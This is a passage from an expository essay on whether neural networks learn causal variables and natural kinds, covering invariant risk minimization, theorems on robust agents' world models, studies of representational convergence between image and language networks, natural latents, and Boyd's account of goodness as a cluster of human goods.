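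*Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves that if just one latent variable with a cause is never intervened on, the data may not determine the variables, even when the learner already knows which variables cause which. Suppose B := A + noise, and nobody ever intervenes on B. Define C as B − 2A, which equals −A plus the same noise. A learner could describe all the data using either A and B or A and C, so it couldn't tell whether raising A raises or lowers the other variable. Interventions on A don't help, because both descriptions remain correct.

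### Invariant risk minimization

An ordinary collection of photographs doesn't include an intervention on every latent variable, but engineers often know roughly where each photograph came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to use that knowledge. In its example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass therefore varies between countries, while the link between cows and their shape presumably doesn't. Engineers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys the information about which links are stable.

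They illustrate the idea with a model of three variables, in which the learner has to predict Y:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²
Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. Suppose σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of Y are then:

| Variables used | Environment with σ² = 10 | Environment with σ² = 20 |
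|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.952X₂ | 0.976X₂ |
| Both | 0.091X₁ + 0.909X₂ | 0.048X₁ + 0.952X₂ |

A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data relies mostly on X₂, which predicts more accurately than X₁ in both environments. But if someone sets X₂ to a million, the model's prediction will be far off. Only the rule that uses X₁ alone is the same in both environments, and it still works after any intervention on X₁ or X₂.

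Invariant risk minimization searches for rules like this. Let Φ be a representation of the input, w the final rule that turns the representation into an answer, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The objective is to choose Φ and w so as to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), on condition that w is the best possible rule for Φ in every environment e.

A representation that included X₂ would need a different final rule in each environment, so the condition excludes it. The full problem is very hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. In the practical version, Φ itself gives the answer, and training minimizes

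Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero when rescaling the answers would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ determines how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

Even on very simple problems, this practical version can miss the invariant rule and generalize to new environments worse than ordinary training does (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*).

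Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that the difficulty is more fundamental. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the relationship between "environmental" features and the label varies. Suppose a learner distinguishes cows from camels, and two environmental features measure the amount of grass and the number of fences, each with a variance of 1. Their averages in pictures of camels are the negatives of their averages in pictures of cows, which are as follows:

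| | Grass | Fences | Grass + fences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second country | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The sum of the two features has a stable relationship to cows, although neither feature does on its own. A representation that includes the sum therefore meets the condition. It also has a lower loss than one that uses only the animal's shape, because it contains more information, but it will fail in a country where camels graze on fenced grass. A third training country with averages of 3 and 3 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would have averaged 6 there.

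Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that when the mixing is linear, invariant risk minimization finds the right rule if there are more training environments than environmental features, apart from some exceptional cases. With fewer environments, its best solution typically relies on environmental features, and an outdoor photograph might have hundreds of them.

When the mixing is nonlinear, even many environments may not be enough. The proof draws a region around nearly all the data from each training environment. It then constructs a rule that uses only the invariant features inside these regions and all the features, as ordinary training would, everywhere else. The penalty is tiny because so few training examples fall outside the regions. But data from a new environment with sufficiently different averages will lie almost entirely outside them, and if the correlations are reversed there, the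 rule can be wrong about nearly every case.

This rule is contrived in the same way as "grue". The theorem proves that the objective allows such a rule, not that training would find it. A network's bias toward simple functions might well keep it from learning the rule, but then its success would be due to that bias, not to invariant risk minimization.

An invariant feature also may not be a cause of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in their model, the invariant features could cause the label or the label could cause them, and the data would look the same. This may not matter much for recognizing a natural kind, since a stable effect, such as the density of gold, can be enough.

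### Tests on real data

To check whether a method has recovered the true causal variables, researchers have to know what those variables are. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), they have had to choose between simple artificial data, which are unrealistic, and real data, where they can measure how well a method performs a practical task but can't tell what it has recovered. As a compromise, *CausalVerse* provides realistic simulated images and videos for which the true variables are available. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (May 2026) still needed these simulations because real datasets rarely come with labels for their latent variables.

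There has been more progress on real data when the variables are given. *CDFM* (2026) presents a network trained entirely on artificial causal systems. It did well at inferring the causal arrows in data from a light tunnel, an automated physical apparatus whose causal relations experimenters have verified, and at identifying which variable was the cause in each of 95 pairs from various sciences. But people had already chosen what to measure in the tunnel. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls finding relations among observed variables causal discovery, and distinguishes it from causal representation learning, which has to find the variables too. A network that can infer causal relations from a table of measurements may be unable to find both the variables and their relations from a video of the same apparatus.

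### Does robustness require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead assume that an agent already copes well with changes in its environment and ask what it must have learned.

The agent makes a decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible average payoff:

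regret = average payoff of the best policy − average payoff of the agent's policy.

The environment then changes through what Richens and Everitt call local interventions. Each one alters a variable according to a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. The agent knows which intervention or mixture it faces but can't retrain.

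Their first theorem is that if an agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions determine all the causal arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The second theorem allows for imperfect agents. If an agent's regret is always below some small bound, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the bound. Weak causal links may be lost. Both theorems hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as those where a variable affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average. A third theorem gives the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

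The proof treats the agent's choices between gambles as measurements. Suppose a sailor has to decide whether to sail without seeing the weather or the barometer. Staying in port is worth 0, sailing in calm weather is worth 1, and sailing into a storm is worth −9. Let s be the probability of a storm if someone lowers the air pressure. An imaginary experimenter with control of the weather announces that they will lower the pressure with probability q, and will otherwise make sure it is calm. The average value of sailing is then

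q × [(1 − s) − 9s] + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 10qs.

The best policy is to sail when q is below 1/(10s) and to stay in port when it is above. If we raise q gradually and the sailor switches from sailing to staying in port at q = 0.125, we can conclude that s = 0.8.

If the experimenter pushes down the barometer needle instead of lowering the pressure, the probability of a storm in the earlier example is 0.2, so a sailor who always decides correctly will change decisions at q = 0.5. The change comes at the same point if the experimenter pushes the needle up. We can infer from the sailor's decisions alone that the needle has no effect on storms. A sailor who thought that the needle brought storms would have stayed in port too often.

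The full proof repeats this for every variable, starting with those that affect the payoff directly and working backwards through their causes, each time holding the other variables fixed. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and the reconstructed models were more accurate when the agent's regret was lower.

The objection that the theorem assumes what it proves is partly fair, since responding correctly to every intervention seems to require causal knowledge already. But the agent reveals only its decisions, which depend on a single quantity, the average payoff. It isn't obvious that those decisions would be enough to reconstruct how the hidden variables affect one another.

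### World models in goal-directed agents

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change anything else that affects the payoff. This holds for classifying a photograph but not for steering a robot. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent must be able to eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of P(next state | current state, action) for every combination of states and actions.

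The agent receives goals made up of several subgoals in sequence, such as going to one place and then another, and sometimes a choice between two such sequences. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then its choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

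For example, if P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

This proof also relies on observing when an agent's choice changes. Imagine a robot with a lever that opens a door 30% of the time. We offer it a choice between two goals for 100 pulls of the lever: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the robot is a perfect agent, it will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" as k rises past about 30. We can then infer that the probability is about 0.3 without looking inside the robot.

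Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. They constructed a policy that is best for every such goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. They then tested their method for recovering a model from an agent's choices in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model if they did well enough on average.

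Pursuing many goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with many changes to the environment. Suppose an agent records the air pressure and the barometer reading every hour. It can plan using the probabilities of the next hour's readings without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. It would need to know this only if something other than its usual actions, such as someone pushing the needle, began to interfere with the pressure or the needle. So an agent could have a world model in this sense and still mistake a correlate for a cause.

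### Which networks meet the conditions?

The theorem about robust agents assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable that influences the payoff, including hidden ones. In an environment with 20 yes-or-no variables, the proof may require testing each variable under every setting of the other 19, or about 10 million combinations. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

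None of the networks described so far meets the condition. Some of the Waterbirds networks, for example, failed when the background changed. We therefore can't use the theorem to infer what these networks have learned. Failing the condition doesn't show that they lack a causal model, since an agent might have one and use it badly. The orbit networks fall outside both theorems because researchers trained and tested them only to predict paths, not to make decisions under interventions or to pursue goals.

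Meeting the condition may also be impossible, however long training lasts. If two causal models fit the training data equally well but require different decisions after some intervention, no training method can guarantee low regret under both. Rewarding robustness favors networks that learn the causal model, but the impossibility results still apply. The network needs data that distinguish the models, or an inductive bias that happens to favor the right one.

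The two theorems by Richens and his co-authors show that someone could reconstruct a causal model or a world model from the agent's choices. They don't show that the network has a separate internal representation of each variable, or that it plans by consulting a model.

The theorems also assume that the variables are given. In the earlier theorem, the person reconstructing the model knows the list of variables and how the payoff depends on them, and the definition of a local intervention presupposes that list. In the later one, the agent observes the complete state of its environment. So neither theorem explains how a learner could identify variables such as pressure and storms from pixels, which is the problem that causal representation learning is meant to solve.

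Results like that of Buchholz and colleagues address this problem, but they define the right variables as the ones that interventions act on separately. Suppose the lamp in the photographic studio turns redder as it dims, and nobody can change its color without changing its brightness. A learner with data from that studio should recover one variable for the lamp, or two if the studio has colored filters. Schölkopf and colleagues accept this consequence and say that the right level of detail depends on the tasks and on which interventions are possible. Two networks could therefore recover different variables without either being wrong, if their data came from different interventions.

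## If different networks arrive at the same concepts, have they found natural kinds?

If networks that learned from different data arrive at the same concepts, those concepts may reflect something in the world. Scientists sometimes reason this way. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water and the blue of the sky, yet they roughly agreed. This agreement persuaded most of the remaining skeptics that molecules exist.

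The strength of this argument depends on how likely the networks would be to agree even if the grouping they learned were not a natural kind. Suppose two networks will both learn a grouping 90% of the time if it is a natural kind, and only 1% of the time if it isn't. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that it is a kind by 0.9/0.01 = 90. But if the networks share so much training data that they would both learn the grouping 60% of the time even if it weren't a kind, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

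### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text might both learn to represent that scene. Huh and colleagues compare this to convergent realism, the view that successful sciences are converging on the truth.

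Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations suit many tasks at once, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also tend to learn simple functions, a bias that Huh and colleagues think grows with size, so large networks should arrive at similar solutions even when many others would fit the data.

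They also prove convergence for an idealized world in which every photograph and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. Their learners are trained to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best representation gives observations a and b a similarity of

ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. These probabilities are the same for the photographs as for the captions, so both learners end up with the same similarities.

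This formula measures only how often things occur together. In the earlier barometer example, the needle was down on 20 days out of 100, storms came on 20 days, and both happened on 16. Their similarity would be ln(0.16/0.04) = ln 4, or about 1.4. The value would be the same whether the needle caused the storms, the storms moved the needle, or air pressure caused both. So two learners could converge perfectly in this sense and have learned only which things occur together, which is much less than Khalidi requires of a natural kind.

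Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs and captions don't correspond one to one. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. They therefore expect networks to converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

### Counting shared neighbors

Two networks usually have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare their activity directly. Instead they compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues list the k nearest neighbors of each item in each network and calculate

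overlap = average over all items of (number of neighbors on both lists) / k.

Suppose an image network sees photographs of five things and a language network reads their captions. Real networks encode each item as hundreds or thousands of numbers, but one number per item is enough to show how the measure works.

| | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network's encoding | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
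| Nearest neighbor | dog | wolf | dog | bus | car |
| Language network's encoding | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Nearest neighbor | dog | cat | dog | bus | car |

With k = 1, the networks have the same nearest neighbor for every item except the dog, which looks like a wolf but appears in text more like a cat. The overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. With k = 2, the dog's neighbors are the wolf and the cat in both networks, and the other items' neighbors also match, so the overlap is 1. A larger k makes a high score easier to reach, and with k = 4 any two networks would score 1, because each item's neighbors would be all four of the other items.

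Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors the two networks shared. Better language models shared more neighbors with the image networks, but the overlap never rose above 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. In a smaller study of color, they found that statistics from images alone and from text alone arranged colors in roughly the same way, and that both arrangements resembled how people perceive color.

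### How much agreement is due to chance?

Other measures compare the distances between items as well as their lists of neighbors. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each network has a table of the similarities between all pairs of items, and CKA is roughly the correlation between the two tables. For the five items above, CKA is about 0.96.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that scores like CKA rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that results from pairing n pictures with captions at random as

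√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ measure how many directions each network's activity effectively varies in. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.02 if both numbers are 20, and about 0.2 if both are 200. For neighbor overlap it is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, however wide the networks are.

Deeper networks can also get a higher similarity score by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers, for example, allow 768 comparisons.

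Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and then recalculating the highest score. They repeat this many times and find a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

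Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. The networks did not agree on the distances between neighbors. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near which others, but not on the overall arrangement of the items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

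### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Two networks may share nearest neighbors and still have very different standards of similarity. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a red sports car might be a truck in both networks, simply because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the comparison with larger sets. When the set grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between an image network's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbors, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. In one of their illustrations, the image network's nearest neighbor is a car in the same pose, and the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

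An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. But pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same large sets, so the drop isn't inevitable. When Koepke and colleagues increased k to 1% of the items, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. The networks evidently represent similar broad categories but differ in which members of a category they place closest together.

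Perhaps short captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with length but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each network. The rankings from images and from text agreed only 51–58% as well as those from two image networks. Within a single class of object the figure was 77–85%, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that the disagreement is mainly about fine detail.

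They also tested newer language models. Agreement with image networks leveled off as the models' scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose, but it kept rising somewhat with scores on simpler language tests. Koepke and colleagues compare networks to animals, such as a tick that senses heat and a bat that hears echoes, whose perceptual worlds differ but can overlap.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important contrast is between which items a network relates and how far apart it puts them. To compare relations across a whole set, they use the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In the five-item example, both networks have the same tree (wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–car and car–bus), even though the link from wolf to dog is three times as long in the language network.

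In all 204 pairs of networks that You and colleagues compared, the trees shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. They then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and τ sets how closely they have to match. If τ is 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts as only 0.39 of a link. At that setting, the average tree score fell to 35% of its original value, and the average neighbor score fell to 39%. Stricter settings also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more.

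Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for this pattern. On their account, a network represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each attribute, such as fur or wheels. Objects that share many attributes become neighbors in any good network, but each network gives the attributes different weights, so the distances differ. Noise from limited data adds to the differences. If this account is right, networks should agree more about common words, and Bangachev et al. found that they do. The disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have about a tenth of the noise.

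This account fits natural kinds well, because members of a kind share many attributes. But a shared attribute that is merely a correlate, like the gardener's red tags, would also make networks more likely to agree.

### Different standards of agreement

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict partly because some use stronger criteria than others. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every item's neighbors. The reverse isn't true, as the five items show. Huh and colleagues' proof is about the strongest criterion, agreement on every distance, but their main evidence is about agreement on neighbors, one of the weakest.

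Adding items changes the criterion too. With k fixed at 10, the tenth neighbor gets closer, so the test measures a finer scale. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to this effect. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, overlap fell much faster between images and text than between two image networks, and it barely fell between language models that differed only in their random starting weights.

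Shi and colleagues' stronger objection to the evidence from spanning trees is that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor. In the five-item example, these nearest-neighbor links are three of the four, all except cat–car. In real pairs of image and language networks, they made up about 88% of the shared links. In nearly all pairs, the networks shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models shared more of them. The trees therefore add only a little to the evidence from nearest neighbors.

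Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration removes the trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and in some model families that level rises faster with model size than the score does. In the first LLaMA family, tested at only three sizes, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, larger models still tended to have higher calibrated CKA in all four families. But preparing the data differently could reverse the trend at a fixed layer. So it is still unclear whether networks are converging on a shared map.

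Two networks' internal maps can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the world. If a network multiplies its internal activity by any invertible matrix V and the next layer multiplies by V⁻¹, its outputs don't change. But V can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between points in the map and sometimes which points are nearest neighbors. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to reproduce their inputs, using plain gradient descent. The distances didn't match closely in any of the 48 pairs, however much data the networks had. With a penalty on large weights, they matched reliably.

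Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that anyone who claims that networks share a representation must therefore specify which changes count as mere changes of description. Rotating all the activity leaves both CKA and neighbor overlap the same, but stretching one direction can change both. A measure that ignored all such stretching could miss changes in how a network extends a new property to other items, as happened with the canaries and oaks.

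### Agreement before training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than models with random weights. If networks agree because they have all learned about the same world, training should instead make them more alike. The study compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Raw CKA scores can be misleading, as Gröger and colleagues showed, but neighbor overlap, which chance affects much less, was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

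Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so any agreement between them must come from their shared design and the text they both receive. Two transformers with random weights, for example, will presumably each produce similar activity for prompts with many words in common. Training then gives each model its own ways of processing the prompt. A high agreement score between trained networks therefore needs comparison with untrained ones before it counts as evidence of learning. Trained models may still agree for reasons other than their design, since training may replace one source of agreement with another.

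Trained models were also more alike on problems that they got wrong:

| Problems | Average CKA between models |
|---|---|
| At most 4 of 14 models correct | 0.897 |
| At least 10 of 14 models correct | 0.830 |
| Mathematics, hard | 0.76 |
| Mathematics, easy | 0.89 |

The first two rows cover all subjects together. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because few methods lead to the right answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. Usama and Chang suggest that in the other subjects, models spread their attention widely when they can't solve a problem, and so end up with similar, uninformative representations.

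The models' representations were also more similar in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where its activity first indicated whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode a question in similar ways and then diverge as they produce an answer.

### Natural latents

Measurements like these show how much existing networks agree, but not whether future learners will have to. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2021 that they will, at least about some things. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away. A short summary captures what does make a difference, and a wide range of learners, including people, will use roughly the same summaries. For example, a liter of air contains more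 than 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are nearly all that matters to someone across the room. (Whether human values are also a natural abstraction is a separate question.)

Wentworth and David Lorell developed part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, and explain them with latent variables of their own. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

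- Λ makes the two pieces independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anyone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about one piece from the other.
- Alice can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Take a biased coin, and let X₁ and X₂ be two runs of 10,000 tosses each. If the first run has 7,000 heads, we should expect about 7,000 in the second. But if we already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first run tells us nothing more about the second, so the bias meets the first condition. It also meets the second, to a good approximation, because the share of heads in either run will typically be within √(0.7 × 0.3/10,000), or about 0.005, of the true bias. Other latent variables fail at least one condition:

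| Latent variable | Makes the runs independent? | Can we recover it from either run? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, very nearly |
| The full record of the first run | Yes | No, only from the first |
| Whether the bias is above 50% | No | Yes, unless the bias is very close to 50% |
| The result of the first toss | No | No, only from the first |

The third row fails the first condition because a coin that favors heads might favor them slightly or strongly. If the first run were 90% heads, we would still expect about 90% in the second.

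The theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent variable, Λ, is natural, it is a function of any latent variable of Bob's that makes the two runs independent. When the conditions hold exactly, this follows because Alice can calculate Λ from either run and always gets the same answer. Once the value of Bob's latent variable is fixed, the runs are independent. If Λ could still vary, the two calculations would vary independently and sometimes give different answers. They never do, so Bob's latent variable must determine Λ.

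Bob might track the odds of heads instead of the probability, in which case Alice's 0.7 corresponds to Bob's 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. He might also track irrelevant facts, such as the coin's mint date, and Alice's bias would still be a function of what he knows. The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Alice's latent variable can take only a finite number of values, X₁ and X₂ still share ε bits of information once we know Bob's latent variable, and X₁ and X₂ each leave δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's when taken alone. Then Bob's latent variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

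*Natural Latents* also proves that no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation, and suggests why learners might favor natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that carries everything one piece of data reveals about the other, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It is also the most a learner can work out from either piece alone, which suits a learner that can't rely on any single input. If an old theory's predictions are right and its latent variables are natural, those variables should have counterparts in a better theory. Temperature, for example, survived when physicists began explaining heat as motion instead of as a fluid.

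Natural latents resemble natural kinds as Khalidi describes them. Suppose we divide the evidence about lumps of metal into two sets, one containing color and density and the other containing melting point and reaction to acid. The identity of the metal explains most of the connection between the two sets, and a chemist can usually identify the metal from either one.

### What the theorem assumes

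The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data. This excludes Goodman's riddle, because someone who expects grue emeralds makes different predictions from someone who expects green ones. The theorem doesn't explain why two learners with the same limited evidence should make the same predictions, and real networks often don't. It also doesn't show that natural latents are common, since that depends on the world and on how we divide up the data.

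A translation also may not preserve individual variables. In the photographic studio described earlier, one learner could describe each picture by the size of the animal and the brightness of the lamp, and another could use two mixtures of them. If each half of every photograph reveals both size and brightness, and nothing else connects the halves, then size and brightness together form a natural latent. The two mixtures together also form one, because each pair determines the other. The theorem guarantees that the two learners have the same information, but it doesn't favor size and brightness over the mixtures, even though turning up the lamp changes only brightness in the first description and both variables in the second.

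A more serious problem arises when a correlate always accompanies a category. Suppose every waterbird in a collection of photographs is on water and every landbird is on land. Let X₁ be the bird and X₂ the background, and consider a latent variable with two values, "waterbird on water" and "landbird on land". We can recover its value from either the bird or the background. If nothing else connects the bird and the background, they are also independent given this variable, so it is a natural latent of this collection. Two learners could translate the variable perfectly between their models and both be unsure how to classify a duck on a lawn. The theorem still holds for the data they saw, but a natural latent of one collection of photographs need not be a natural kind.

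### From agreement to kinds

Two image networks share far more neighbors than an image network and a language model do, but they also share more of the things that could make them agree without having found a kind, such as their training pictures and design. Agreement between an image network and a language model is therefore better evidence of a kind, but it mostly concerns broad categories.

Even when an image network and a language model agree, their agreement isn't fully independent. People decide what to photograph, and they usually write captions about whatever they already have words for. A language model that groups wolves with dogs has learned partly from writers who do the same. An image network trained without captions can't have learned the grouping from those writers, so its agreement with the language model is reasonable evidence that the members of a category such as animals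 or vehicles share many properties that show up in pictures. This is roughly what Boyd and Slater require of a kind. The agreement doesn't show that either network represents what holds the categories together.

Networks also make the same mistakes, as the earlier experiments with adversarial examples and altered animals showed. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits and vehicles all relied on the digit. This is awkward for the Platonic hypothesis because Huh and colleagues list the bias toward simple functions as a cause of convergence, and the same bias can make networks converge on a shortcut. Huh and colleagues think this is less likely in networks trained for many tasks, and they allow that systems built for a single purpose may rely on shortcuts. They also acknowledge that researchers tend to build similar systems for similar hardware and often want them to reason like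 people.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity scores can't show what a network represents. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a network is shown either a dog or a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs, in which case responding to the horse would be a mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light. Two networks with the same pattern would have the same neighbors on either interpretation. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the rest of the network does with the pattern, which may help settle what it represents.

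Disagreement isn't good evidence against kinds either, since networks trained for different purposes could classify jade differently without error, as toolmakers and chemists do.

Agreement between networks would be more informative if researchers chose networks likely to make different mistakes. For example, they could train one network on waterbirds that are nearly always on water, and another on waterbirds that are nearly always on land. The background would be a strong cue for both networks, but in opposite directions. If both still gave the same answer for a duck pasted onto a new background, the correlation with water could not explain their agreement.

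## Do value words name kinds that a network could find?

A network's mistakes about value concepts can be harder to recognize than its mistake in calling a duck on a lawn a landbird. A value concept is a learned concept, such as harm, honesty or what people want, that engineers intend to guide a system's behavior. They teach these concepts largely through examples, such as answers that people have rated as helpful or harmful. If "harm" names a kind, a network might find what the examples have in common and recognize harms that nobody had thought of. But if harms have nothing in common except that people object to them, the examples are a much poorer guide to new cases.

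### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, argues that goodness, like a biological species, is a cluster of properties. Health is his simpler example from outside ethics. Medical research sometimes shows that one condition is healthier than another when most people would have guessed the opposite. Other comparisons have no answer, and any definition precise enough to settle them all would be artificial.

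Boyd's account of goodness starts from human needs. Some are medical, and others are psychological or social, such as the needs for friendship, cooperation, art and control over one's own life. Whatever satisfies an important need is a human good. Boyd claims that these goods occur together in many different circumstances, partly because each, in moderation, makes the others easier to get. Social mechanisms also help keep them together, and these probably include mutual respect, democracy, education and rules of courtesy. For Boyd, goodness is this cluster of goods together with the mechanisms that unify it. An action or policy is good to the extent that it tends to produce the goods or sustain the mechanisms.

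Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort conflict if engineers push any of them to an extreme, but a good design achieves a fair amount of each. Better technology allows more of all three. We have to find out empirically which goods belong to the cluster, and some of the experiments are historical. Boyd thinks that nobody could have understood how democracy supports other goods before the first limited democracies existed.

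On this theory, "good" refers to the cluster because the cluster causally regulates how people use the word. People can recognize many of their own and others' needs, and they revise what they call good as they learn more about those needs. The regulation doesn't have to be perfect. Most people have probably believed that morality comes from God, which Boyd's theory denies, but their judgments could still follow human needs fairly well. Similarly, biologists before Darwin described anatomy accurately even though they attributed adaptations to God's design.

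If Boyd is right, a network could learn goodness from examples and extend it to new policies. It would have to learn what helps people, which is causal knowledge, because good actions such as a vaccination and an apology have similar effects on human needs but little else in common. It could also make mistakes where the usual mechanisms stop working. People who don't feel lonely usually have friends who help them when they are in trouble, but suppose a pill removed the feeling of loneliness without providing company. A network that used the absence of that feeling as its sign of a good life would classify the pill as good, even if people who took it gradually lost their friends.

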